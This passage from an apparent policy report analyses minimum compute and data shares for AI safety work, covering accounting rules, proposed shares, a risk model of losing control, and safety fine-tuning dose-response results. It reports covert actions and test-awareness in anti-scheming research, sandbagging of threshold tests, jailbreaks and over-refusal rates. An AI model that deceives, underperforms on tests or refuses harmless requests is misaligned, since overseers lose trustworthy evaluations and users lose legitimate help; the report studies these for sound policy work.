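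Suppose such a run takes 100,000 GPU-hours in a company that uses 10 million in total, and a tenth of the prompts are harmful requests. Counting the whole run as safety adds one percentage point to the company's safety share, while counting a tenth of it adds 0.1 points. Dean and Larsen's rule adds nothing, because the run improves capabilities. Dividing the run by prompts may overstate the compute spent on safety, because a refusal is usually much shorter than the solution to a programming problem, and a tenth of the prompts may therefore use well under a tenth of the compute.

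Much ordinary safety fine-tuning would therefore not count towards a minimum that used Dean and Larsen's categories. Developers could count a separate round of training that only taught the model to refuse, if it didn't improve capabilities. The safety stage that Zhao and colleagues built into mid-training probably wouldn't qualify, since it mixes explanations of harmful requests with mathematics problems. Even removing dangerous documents from training data is hard to classify, because "filtering data" is on the list of central capabilities activities, although this kind of filter is meant to remove knowledge from the model.

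This result is strange for a safety minimum, but Dean and Larsen were designing a ceiling on capabilities research, where the dangerous mistake is to let capabilities work through under another name. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say they would much rather classify harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to escape it, and that reasonable experts would apply in largely the same way even if they disagree about how useful a project is for capabilities.

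Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest definition that meets these demands would classify everything an AI company does as capabilities. They reject it partly because companies should be free to spend their remaining compute on safety. But they suggest that if their own definition proves too hard to apply, regulators could stop exempting narrow safety activities. That change would make a ceiling on capabilities compute stricter, but it would make a safety minimum impossible to meet, since no work would count as safety. States that want both a ceiling and a minimum should probably write two definitions and accept that some work will fall under neither or both.

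A strict definition would also affect how developers train. If safety examples count only in a separate run, a developer close to the minimum has a reason to take them out of the main run, even if the model learns better when they are mixed in. Under a loose definition, a developer could add a few safety prompts to a large training run and count all of it as safety compute.

Interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers internally, is also hard to classify because its findings may improve a model's abilities. A researcher who finds the part of a model involved in deception may also learn why the model fails at long calculations, and a colleague may use that to build a better one. Perhaps nobody can foresee this when the experiment runs. The company makes a disclosure every two weeks, so it has to classify the work long before its effects are clear. It can either go by the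 work's purpose, which is easier to record than its effects but also easier to misstate, or revise old disclosures later.

Evaluations, or tests of a model, similarly have two uses. A company can test whether a model can break into computer systems both to detect a danger and to measure how far its training has come. Dean and Larsen's illustration of the database includes a sample entry for a research job of 12,400 GPU-hours that runs a script called "evals.py" on a dataset called "rl-envs-v2". A reviewer could not tell from those names whether the job tested for dangerous behaviour or measured progress at programming, and would have to read the code or ask the owner.

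Monitoring is easier to identify, because its log entry links to the work being monitored, but it may not belong in a safety minimum. Dean and Larsen keep misuse classifiers separate from research, so anyone using the numbers can choose whether to include them. A treaty meant to encourage research or safety training should exclude monitoring, because the compute spent on it grows mostly with use of the product.

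### Broader definitions and the evidence from benchmarks

Anthropic used a less strict rule for its figure of about 6%, excluding mixed work only if it served capability at least as much as safety. Suppose that the 64% for capabilities research in the example disclosure includes 3 percentage points of work that is mainly for safety and 5 points that serve both aims equally. The safety share of research is then 5.9% under Dean and Larsen's rule, 10.3% (7 out of 68) under Anthropic's rule, and 17.6% under a rule that also counts the equal cases. The last two rules require a judgement about which benefit is larger, and honest accountants are more likely to disagree about that than about whether the work benefits capability at all.

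IFP, an American think tank, uses an even broader category. It proposes that if automated AI research crosses certain danger thresholds, companies should have incentives to move resources to other uses, including research that makes further automation safer. IFP counts both work on the models themselves and work that strengthens society's resilience as such research. A company could therefore presumably count the compute it uses to find and fix weaknesses in other people's software. This may well prevent more harm than another round of refusal training, but it doesn't change how the company's own model behaves.

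A regulator could judge a training run by its results rather than its purpose, and count it as safety work if the model then did better on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. But a company could train a larger model in the usual way, see its safety results improve, and claim the computing as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks with a score for general capability, which combined their results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety results rose closely with general capability and with the computing used in training. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

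Not every safety benchmark followed this pattern, so a regulator could use only those that are largely independent of general capability. The correlations are also limited evidence of what a particular training run contributed. Companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, so both scores could rise together even if safety training caused much of the improvement in safety. To measure one run's effect, a developer would have to test the same model with and without it. A safety property that improves along with capability is still worth having, but the case for requiring a minimum is weaker there because developers would pay for the improvement anyway.

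AI Futures Project would avoid most of this classification by requiring companies to publish the results and, with some approved exceptions, the code of everything they run on their safety allocation. Companies could still use the allocation for capabilities research, but they would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. An auditor would then mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for. The drawback is that safety researchers might avoid experimenting on the company's best models and code, because anything they used could become public. Their findings would then be less relevant to the systems that matter most.

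AI Futures Project is unsure how much openness to require, and suggests starting with an allocation small enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities. The publication rule also suits research far better than safety training. To count the fine-tuning of a commercial model, a company would have to publish much of the data and methods that make the model worth buying, so the rule would leave most safety training out of the share, as Dean and Larsen's does.

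## Proposed minimum shares and whether more compute brings more safety

Proposals for a minimum safety share range from 5% to a third, and few of them calculate how much safety that share would produce. *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) proposes the highest share, at least a third of AI research and development budgets for safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. A first version appeared in October 2023. In the same month, Chinese and Western scientists who had met at Ditchley Park in England asked leading developers to spend the same fraction on safety. The scientists did not represent their governments, but their statement shows that experts from rival countries can agree on a number.

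A rule that reserves a third of the research budget for safety may give safety teams much less than a third of the compute. Suppose a company spends $70 million of a $100 million research budget on chips and most of the rest on staff. Its safety teams must receive $33 million. If they spend $20 million of that on staff, they have about $13 million left for chips, or 19% of the research compute. A budget minimum lets the company choose the split between staff and chips, so it would count spending on researchers who read a model's answers by hand, which a compute minimum leaves out. It also depends on prices, and a company that owns its chips can set the price its own safety team pays for them.

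AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for capabilities research. It gives the 70% and 25% figures as examples in a plan that its staff wrote in about a week. The safety minimum would start at around 5%, and the project recommends testing values between 5% and 20% before any emergency.

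The 25% minimum is meant to support safety research that needs a lot of computing and to make use of chips that a slowdown would free. According to the project, a high enough safety minimum could itself slow development. A share chosen to slow companies down may be larger than safety researchers can use well.

ptd's LessWrong post also arrives at 25%, by analogy with the costs of nuclear power plants. The minimum would apply once models reach 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The analogy gives a sense of what a dangerous industry can afford, but it is weak support for a particular input. A nuclear plant's safety costs largely follow from what regulators require the plant to withstand, whereas a compute minimum would fix the spending without saying what it must achieve.

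Any minimum that takes effect at a certain test score gives companies a reason to keep their models below that score. AI Futures Project warns that a company could train its models to do badly on the relevant tests. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and by having AI systems search the company's research for evidence of it.

IFP's plan would take effect once automated AI research had passed a danger threshold, but it specifies no share of compute for safety. A company could comply by devoting all the freed chips to customers, so the plan does not strictly set a minimum for safety.

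| Proposal | Minimum for safety | Counted in | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | One third of AI research budgets | Money | Immediately |
| Ditchley statement | One third of AI research spending | Money | Immediately |
| AI Futures Project | 5% at first, later about 25% | Compute | Pilot now, full version around the automation of coding |
| ptd | 25% | Compute | At 205 points on the Epoch index |
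| IFP | None | Compute and staff | Once research passes a danger threshold |

Governments have not adopted any of these figures. Gan points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, does not specify how much computing should go to safety research.

The proposals are closer than they look, because a third of a company's research computing is a smaller share of its total computing. In Gan's starting scenario, capabilities and safety research together use 55% of the computing, so a third of research computing would be about 18% of the total. Anthropic's reported safety share is about 6% of research computing and would have to rise more than fivefold to reach a third.

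### A model of what extra safety compute buys

Gan's economic model is the most detailed attempt to connect a safety share with a level of risk. The risk is that humans permanently lose control over AI. The model covers one company's progress from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. This takes 18 months at the starting shares of 50% for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers.

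Progress depends on the square root of the computing that goes into capabilities research, and better AI also makes the research itself faster. If capabilities research gets a constant share *x* of the computing, the company finishes after

> 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ √(*x* ÷ 50%)) months.

Halving *x* to 25% delays the finish from month 18 to month 22. The delay is fairly short because the company's total compute doubles every six months, so it has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

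Meanwhile, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. With a safety share *s*, each month adds

> 0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(*s* ÷ 5%))

units of knowledge, and *S* units multiply the danger by *e*^(−*S*). At a 5% share, the company learns enough to halve the danger about every eight months. At 14.8%, it takes about six. Tripling the share has such a modest effect because half of the learning needs no dedicated computing, for example what a company learns by watching its released models, and the other half has diminishing returns.

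The danger has two parts. One builds up with time, since a capable model has more chances to cause harm the longer it is in use. The other comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. When the company moves at full speed, the two parts are equally large, and three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the increase in capability. The total danger is the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*).

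Finally, Gan limits how much customers can lose. Gan values their services by the square root of computing times model quality, and lets the company take away up to 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Customers' share of computing can therefore fall from 45% to 35.2%, because √(35.2 ÷ 45) is 0.885. The difference goes to safety, which raises its share to 14.8%. No stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, but taking chips only from customers causes no delay.

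If the company spends a constant 14.8% of its computing on safety, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the company spends more of the same allowance early, starting with over a third of its computing and dropping to 5% halfway up the capability scale. This early schedule lowers a starting probability of 25% to 14%.

Both results come from the same cut in *H* of a little under half. The starting probabilities are inputs. Gan takes the 75% from an example by AI Futures Project and the 25% from a forecasting group's estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100.

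Gan's equations also give a dose-response curve for constant shares. The rows for 14.8%, 30.7% and 45.7% correspond to limits on lost services that Gan tested. The row for 25%, and the last column for the two highest shares, are calculated from the same equations. In every row, capabilities research keeps its 50%, and the compute for safety is taken from customer services.

| Safety share | Services customers lose | Catastrophe, starting at 75% | Catastrophe, starting at 25% |
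|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% | 11.5% | 58% | 16% |
| 25% | 25.5% | 46% | 12% |
| 30.7% | 34.5% | 41% | 10% |
| 45.7% | 69.1% | 31% | 7% |

The curve has no sharp bend at which to set a minimum. In the 75% case, the first ten extra points of computing reduce the risk by 17 percentage points, and the last fifteen reduce it by about 10. Someone would still have to decide how much service customers should give up under a treaty based on this curve.

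### The assumptions behind the result

The curve's slope depends mainly on the monthly rate of learning, 0.086, which nobody has measured. Gan derives it from an AI Futures Project example in which strict risk assessments cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to around 40%. AI Futures Project gave these numbers only "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain. Gan treats the 40% as the result of pausing capabilities research for the first 12 months while safety research continues, and chooses the rate that produces it. Gan calls this a modelling choice that makes safety research productive.

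The model therefore assumes that more safety compute brings more safety. If the same pause cut the probability to only 50%, the best schedule would end at 58% instead of 51%. If the pause cut it to 30%, the best schedule would end at 43%.

A larger error in the rate would matter far more. Gan also tests a case in which safety research is only a quarter as productive while the underlying danger stays the same. The risk at full speed is then 97.9%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it to 96.8%. This cuts cumulative hazard by about 12%, compared with 37% for the same share at the original productivity. A government could not tell from the companies' compute accounts alone which of the two cases it faced.

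Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the top of the capability scale, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the danger continues at its full rate, the 14.5% share leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe. Gan also makes an assumption that raises the estimated risk, which is that learning depends on safety's share of the computing and not on the amount, so a company with eight times as many chips learns no faster. When Gan lets the amount matter, the same 14.5% reduces the risk from 59% to 35%.

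The best share barely changes across these cases. Gan looks for a constant share that a regulator could choose before knowing how well safety research works. In the ten versions where safety research does not also improve capabilities, the chosen share brings risk to within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest level the regulator could have reached with full knowledge. This is useful for treaty drafters, who have to settle on a number early. But the share is stable largely because the company devotes about as much to safety research as the limit on lost services allows, whether that research works well or badly.

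A regulator can lose more by being wrong about spillovers, the capability gains that safety research can bring. Gan assumes that each unit of safety compute also does a fifth of a unit of capabilities research. Extra safety work then brings better models sooner, which benefits customers and leaves room under the limit for still more safety work. A regulator who does not know about the spillovers misses up to 5.9 percentage points of risk reduction.

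Gan and AI Futures Project also differ on timing. Gan's model favours early safety research because knowledge gained early reduces more of the danger ahead. AI Futures Project would prefer most of the extra time to come late, when the danger is greater and smarter AI systems can help with alignment research. In Gan's model, safety's share of compute should rise over time relative to customers' share only if safety research becomes more than three times as productive, which is conceivable if AI takes over much of the research. A constant percentage fits neither view well. It gives safety too little compute at the start for Gan, and it slows capabilities research mostly at low levels of capability, where AI Futures Project thinks extra time is least useful.

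The source of the computing for a higher safety share also affects the risk. In Gan's analysis, taking a small additional amount from capabilities research instead of customers reduces the hazard by 25% more, because slower progress gives safety researchers longer to learn. The drawback is that better models arrive later. At the 11.5% limit, Gan finds that capabilities research is the better source if it uses more than 64% of a company's computing.

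Anthropic may be in that position. Gan cites its registration statement for a share sale, which reports that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capabilities research. But the remaining 73% includes free users and other internal work, so capabilities research may be below 64%.

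With AI Futures Project's percentages in Gan's equations, cutting capabilities research from 50% to 5% would move the finish from month 18 to month 33. The project expects the published safety research to help capabilities about as much as another 5% would, which would raise the total to 10% and move the finish to month 28. The first delay, 15 months, is longer than the year that the project thinks China would need to catch up if the United States stopped, and the second, 10 months, is slightly shorter.

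### Why one company's share depends on its rivals'

Gan models a single company under an enforceable rule and uses the 12-month limit to represent all other actors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between several firms. According to Gan, each firm in that model decides once how to divide its resources between speed and safety, and the firms' choices can be compared with a planner's.

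A much simpler race, invented for illustration, shows why the firms' choices depend on each other. Two firms have equal resources. Each one's chance of finishing first is its part of their combined spending on speed, and the chance that its system is safe is the square root of its safety share. A firm gains only if it finishes first with a safe system. The second column gives the share that maximises its chance of doing so:

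| Rival's safety share | Firm's best safety share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% |

A firm loses less ground by spending on safety when its rival is also careful. Without an enforced minimum, the two firms each settle on a 50% safety share, which gives each a 35% chance of winning safely. If both spent 80% on safety, each would have a 45% chance, so both would prefer that outcome. But either firm could then raise its chance to 52% by cutting its own safety share to 60%. An enforced minimum of 80% for both would prevent this.

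The example supports a minimum that binds all competitors and shows why a company's voluntary pledge may not last. AI Futures Project makes a related point about companies that agree among themselves to keep risk down. Trusted risk assessments might let them slow down step by step, but any one of them could start racing again and lead the others to do the same.

However, a minimum safety share does not limit a company's total compute. A firm that must use 80% of its compute for safety can double its chips and have as much compute for capabilities research as a 60% safety share would have left it before the expansion. Doubling the chips also doubles its safety compute, which may be good, but does not slow the race. A government that wanted to slow the race would also need to limit the amount of capabilities research.

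### What particular safety work achieved

Measurements from training runs suggest that some large changes in behaviour take little compute. The classic example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and applied supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback.

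They measured computing in petaflop/s-days, one of which is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for a day:

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, which continued text, into a model that usually did what people asked, using less than 2% as much compute as pretraining. Raters preferred the answers of a fine-tuned version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. Most of this fine-tuning made the model more helpful, so the part that made it safer must have used well under 2% of the pretraining compute. If a treaty had required safety training equal to 25% of pretraining compute, OpenAI would have had to use 910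 petaflop/s-days, 14 times as much as it used for all of this fine-tuning.

The comparison leaves out failed experiments and the research that led to the method, and companies now use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2022. It also gives little evidence of how much the model would have improved with ten times the safety training. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that safety training should be measured as a share of pretraining.

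OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information that matters to the user (Schoen and colleagues, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). The models learned to reason about a written set of principles against deception before acting. Across a wide range of tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

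Part of this steep fall may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested. They did so more often after training, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made covert actions rarer. Comparing a model before and after training also gives only two points on a dose-response curve, which is enough to show that the training had an effect but not whether half as much would have worked nearly as well.

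In one project, Anthropic's AI models proposed and tested ideas on an unsolved problem in AI safety. According to IFP, they improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. This suggests that compute can replace scarce researchers on some problems, which strengthens the case for giving safety teams more chips. But the project covered a single problem with a numerical score and compared the models with only two people. Many safety questions, such as whether a model hides its intentions, have no agreed score to improve.

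The evidence from these projects is at least as much about the method as about the amount of compute. A company that used 25% of its compute on poor safety methods could end up with worse models than one that used 2% on good ones. Safety research may also need less compute than capabilities research, where bigger training runs tend to produce better models. In that case, a company could put equal effort into both and still use much less compute on safety.

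Comparing companies might show whether those with higher safety shares have safer models, but only Anthropic's research share is available, and a correlation needs more than one company. Gan adds that Anthropic's figure relies on "best-effort labels". Even ten published shares would be difficult to interpret. Companies with the most capable models may devote a higher share to safety because their models are more dangerous, which could make a high share look harmful. Richer companies may have both higher shares and better engineers, which would make a high share look more useful than it is.

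A controlled experiment on a whole company is barely possible, since a company cannot repeat a year with a different safety budget. Dose-response experiments on copies of one model are easier to run, but a government would learn from them about safety training and much less about the value of safety research, whose benefits may only appear in a later model.

### A fixed share when development speeds up

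A share that was well chosen at first can lose much of its effect if AI development accelerates. METR found, in an assessment published on 5 November 2026, that Anthropic now improves its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers 1.3 to 3 times as fast possible (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Its estimate from test scores alone is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

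Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute a month and gives 10% to safety. At the old pace, it needs 12 months to reach the next level of capability. The table shows how much safety work it completes before reaching that level at each pace, and what share of compute would restore the original amount.

| Pace | Months to the next level | Safety compute before then | Share needed for 120 units |
|---|---|---|---|
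| Original | 12 | 120 units | 10% |
| 1.3 times | 9.2 | 92 units | 13% |
| 2 times | 6 | 60 units | 20% |
| 3 times | 4 | 40 units | 30% |

The loss of safety compute is larger if the company is adding chips. If total compute doubles every six months, reaching the next level in six months instead of twelve leaves only a third of the safety compute, because the company would have had the most chips in the last six months. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

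Safety research may speed up for the same reason. If AI makes each unit of safety compute twice as productive, 60 units achieve what 120 did before, and the original share is still enough. Anthropic's automated safety project is some evidence for this. But some safety work takes time no matter how much compute is available. People have to read and argue about unclear results, and some kinds of misuse appear only after the public has had a model for months.

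METR measured the pace of capabilities, not of safety research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He also said that the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks increase. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

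METR itself gives two reasons to treat the doubling cautiously. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. IFP reports that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. METR's result probably differs partly because it saw scores for unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the results for public models alone could still fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic cut material from the published assessment.

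AI Futures Project proposes that the government regularly measure AI capabilities and adjust the minimum shares in response. If the pace of AI progress doubled, a regulator could raise a 10% minimum to 20% to help maintain the total computing used for safety, but safety researchers would still have six months instead of twelve before the next level of capability arrived.

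## How much safety data changes a model's behaviour

Researchers have repeatedly measured how a model's behaviour changes with the amount of safety data, mostly on small open models. The first one or two thousand examples usually make a large difference, and tens of thousands more add little. But the result depends so heavily on the choice of examples that no single number would suit every developer.

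### Units of safety data

The simplest unit is the example, one request paired with one answer, but the count depends on the stage at which it is taken. For *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 40,961. They had an AI model write a reasoned answer to each, kept the 2,368 that got full marks from an AI judge, and cut these to 1,000 while preserving a spread of topics and sources. A developer could declare any of these four numbers, or 5,000 if it counted repeats, because training went through the final set five times.

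Counting tokens, unlike counting examples, takes account of length. A one-line refusal may have 30 tokens and an answer that reasons through the case may have 3,000, so 10,000 examples could contain 300,000 tokens or 30 million. But a minimum set in tokens would reward long answers, whether or not the length helps.

A treaty could also set the minimum as a share of the training data, so that the required number of safety examples grows with the dataset. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 20,000 examples, of which 600, or 3%, are for safety. If it fine-tunes on 2 million examples a few years later, a minimum of 600 would be 0.03% of the data, while a minimum of 3% would be 60,000 examples. A share makes sense if other training dilutes the safety examples, but a count makes sense if the model mainly needs to have seen enough different cases. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that a small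 fixed number of harmful documents can affect models of different sizes, which suggests that counts can matter more than shares, at least for harmful data.

The share of safety data also depends on where a training run begins and ends. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on only safety examples, so the share for that run was 100%. A developer who fine-tuned a model on just a hundred safety examples could truthfully report the same share.

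Finally, a treaty could require data on a minimum number of risk categories. Wang and colleagues used eight, including self-harm, privacy and crime. Another safety data set might divide risks into 40 or more. Unless the treaty also set a minimum number of examples per category, one example would be enough to cover a category.

All these units fit supervised fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers. *AlphaAlign* (2025) describes a way to teach a model to reason about safety through rewards alone, so its dose would be zero if measured by the number of worked examples of that reasoning.

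### The experiments of 2023

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and trained three open models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, on the mixtures. Without safety data, one of the models gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8% of the mixture) were enough to reduce it substantially. Results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning did not get worse. But with 2,000 safety examples, the model was overly cautious on more than half of a set of 50 harmless questions, such as where to shoot a photo.

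Meta ran a larger experiment for *Llama 2* (2023). It trained six versions of the model on the same set of about 900,000 examples of helpful answers, plus between zero and about 100,000 safety examples. As the number of safety examples increased, a separate model rated the answers safer on average, and the most unsafe answers gradually disappeared. The average helpfulness score stayed about the same. Meta thought this might be because the model already had so much helpfulness data.

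A thousand safety examples made up 4.8% of Bianchi and colleagues' mixture but only 0.1% of Meta's. If the share matters, Meta needed 22,500 to 45,000 examples to match the share that worked for Bianchi and colleagues. One of Meta's sample requests fits this, since the model learned to refuse to write offensive content only at about 50,000 safety examples, but a single request is very weak evidence. Neither experiment varied the amount of general data, which would be the direct way to separate the two explanations.

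### Experiments on newer models

Wang and colleagues tested two sizes of reasoning model, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They compared 1,000 randomly chosen examples from a data set called SafeChain with all 40,000. The table shows the average share of safe answers on four tests with harmful requests:

| SafeChain examples | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
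|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| 1,000 | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |

The first 1,000 examples raised the share of safe answers by 30 percentage points in the smaller model and 22 in the larger one. The other 39,000 added 5.2 and 3.5 points, so the average gain per example was more than 200 times larger in the first 1,000 than in the rest.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, made a similar comparison on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They trained each model on 2,400 random examples from one of three data sets, and then on the whole set. Two of the sets are versions of TRIDENT, which contains harmful requests with safe answers. The third, WildJailbreak, also contains harmless requests that look harmful, and many of its harmful requests are jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get round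 a model's safety training.

"Unsafe" is the average share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely across six sets of test prompts. "Over-refusal" is the average share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused across five other sets.

| Data set | Examples | Llama: unsafe | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: unsafe | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 5.1% | 35.4% |
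| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 40.4% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% | 4.2% | 35.3% |
| TRIDENT-Core | 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 3.9% | 37.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 33.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 10.1% | 28.5% |

Using all of TRIDENT instead of 2,400 examples reduced unsafe answers by 0.3 to 2.3 points. With WildJailbreak, using 109 times as much data reduced them by 7 points in Llama but only 0.1 in Qwen. The smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance.

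### The shape of the curve

Together, these results suggest a dose-response curve that drops steeply over the first one or two thousand examples and then flattens. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama on 1,200 random examples from TRIDENT-Core and got unsafe answers to 13.1% of harmful requests on average. The figure was 3.1% with 2,400 examples and 2.5% with 26,000. The training settings may have differed, so the drop between 1,200 and 2,400 may not be entirely due to the dose. If it is, doubling the dose removed three quarters of the unsafe answers, and a further elevenfold increase removed less than a fifth of the rest.

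The same minimum number of examples could be ten times too high for one developer and a hundred times too low for another. Negotiators might settle on about 2,000 because this curve, unlike Gan's for a company's safety compute, does seem to bend, but it levels off at very different rates of unsafe answers depending on the dataset and the model. If the parties tolerated unsafe answers to 5% of the requests in Li and colleagues' tests, 2,400 examples from either version of TRIDENT would be enough for Llama, but 262,000 from WildJailbreak would not. For Qwen, 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Core would be enough, but the same number from TRIDENT-Edge would fall just short.

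More safety data can also make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics, which can weaken earlier safety training, and mixed in varying shares of safety examples. With one safety data set, a small number of examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, but larger shares sometimes raised it again. The researchers suspect that the examples covered too few kinds of risk and that the models learned those few patterns too closely. The idea of a minimum dose assumes that the attack success rate stays low at all higher doses, which was not always true here.

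The measured effect of safety data also depends on the metric. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored the same models for both harmful answers and compliance, meaning that the model did not refuse. Compliance was generally higher, because some answers to risky requests were safe without being refusals. A test that counts only refusals as safe would mark those answers as failures, so a developer whose models redirect people helpfully would seem to need more safety data than one whose models just decline.

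### Over-refusal and other costs

More safety data tends to increase over-refusal if nearly every example pairs a harmful request with a refusal. The model can then learn to react to alarming words without considering what the person wants. Bianchi and colleagues saw this at 2,000 examples, and Meta found that false refusals became more common as it added safety data. With all 100,000 of Meta's safety examples, the false-refusal rate was only about 0.05% on ordinary requests but much higher on 210 borderline prompts, such as one asking for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

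*Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary on the model's release, dismisses the 0.05% figure as clearly false and cites problems that the public quickly found. Those people were probably trying much stranger prompts than the ordinary requests in Meta's test, so the two accounts may not conflict. Li and colleagues' high over-refusal rates also come from unusual prompts, chosen to look dangerous, so they do not mean that the models refused half of ordinary requests.

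In those results, the kind of data affected over-refusal more than the amount did. Models trained on TRIDENT, which has no harmless look-alikes, already refused 35% to 52% of the harmless test requests after 2,400 examples, and the remaining data changed this by 5 points at most. With WildJailbreak, which has look-alikes, over-refusal fell as the dose grew. Li and colleagues also trained Llama on three sets of exactly the same size:

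| 2,400 examples | Unsafe | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Only harmful requests | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Only harmless look-alikes | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

All three sets could satisfy a treaty that required 2,400 safety examples. If the treaty counted only harmful requests, it would push developers towards over-refusal. If it also counted harmless look-alikes but set no ratio between the two, a developer that wanted a model that rarely refused requests could comply by filling most of its quota with look-alikes, and its model would give far more unsafe answers.

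In an extreme case, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful political requests, and in the strongest version its unsafe behaviour on much broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But the same model wrongly refused 74% of harmless prompts in a standard over-refusal test, up from 2%, so it may mostly have learned to refuse. In another comparison, the researchers added examples from both sides of the line between harmful and harmless political requests. Refusals of harmless requests near that line fell from 33% to 4%, and refusals of harmful ones fell from 92% to 88%.

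Wang and colleagues faced the same trade-off after training on their 1,000 selected examples. Adding 915 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones raised the share of borderline questions that two of their models answered from 69% to 78%, but lowered the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 94% to 90%. A minimum volume of safety data leaves the developer to decide whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

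Safety training can also make a model worse at reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes a two-stage process in which training a model to reason weakens its safety, and later safety training restores the safety but reduces some of the reasoning ability. The losses were small in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where 1,000 examples lowered average reasoning scores by 1.1 to 3 points in four models and raised them by 1.3 points in the largest. Going from 1,000 to 40,000 SafeChain examples lowered scores by about one more point.

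### Model size and kinds of harm

A treaty would cover models much larger than those in most of these experiments, so it matters whether larger models need more safety data. Bianchi and colleagues got similar results with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, but wrote that they did not know whether the number of examples needed stays constant as models grow.

Wang and colleagues trained five models on the same 1,000 selected examples. The share of safe answers rose by 54.5 points in the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, and by 27.7 in the largest, with 32 billion. They describe this as a diminishing return. But the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to begin with, so they had less room to improve:

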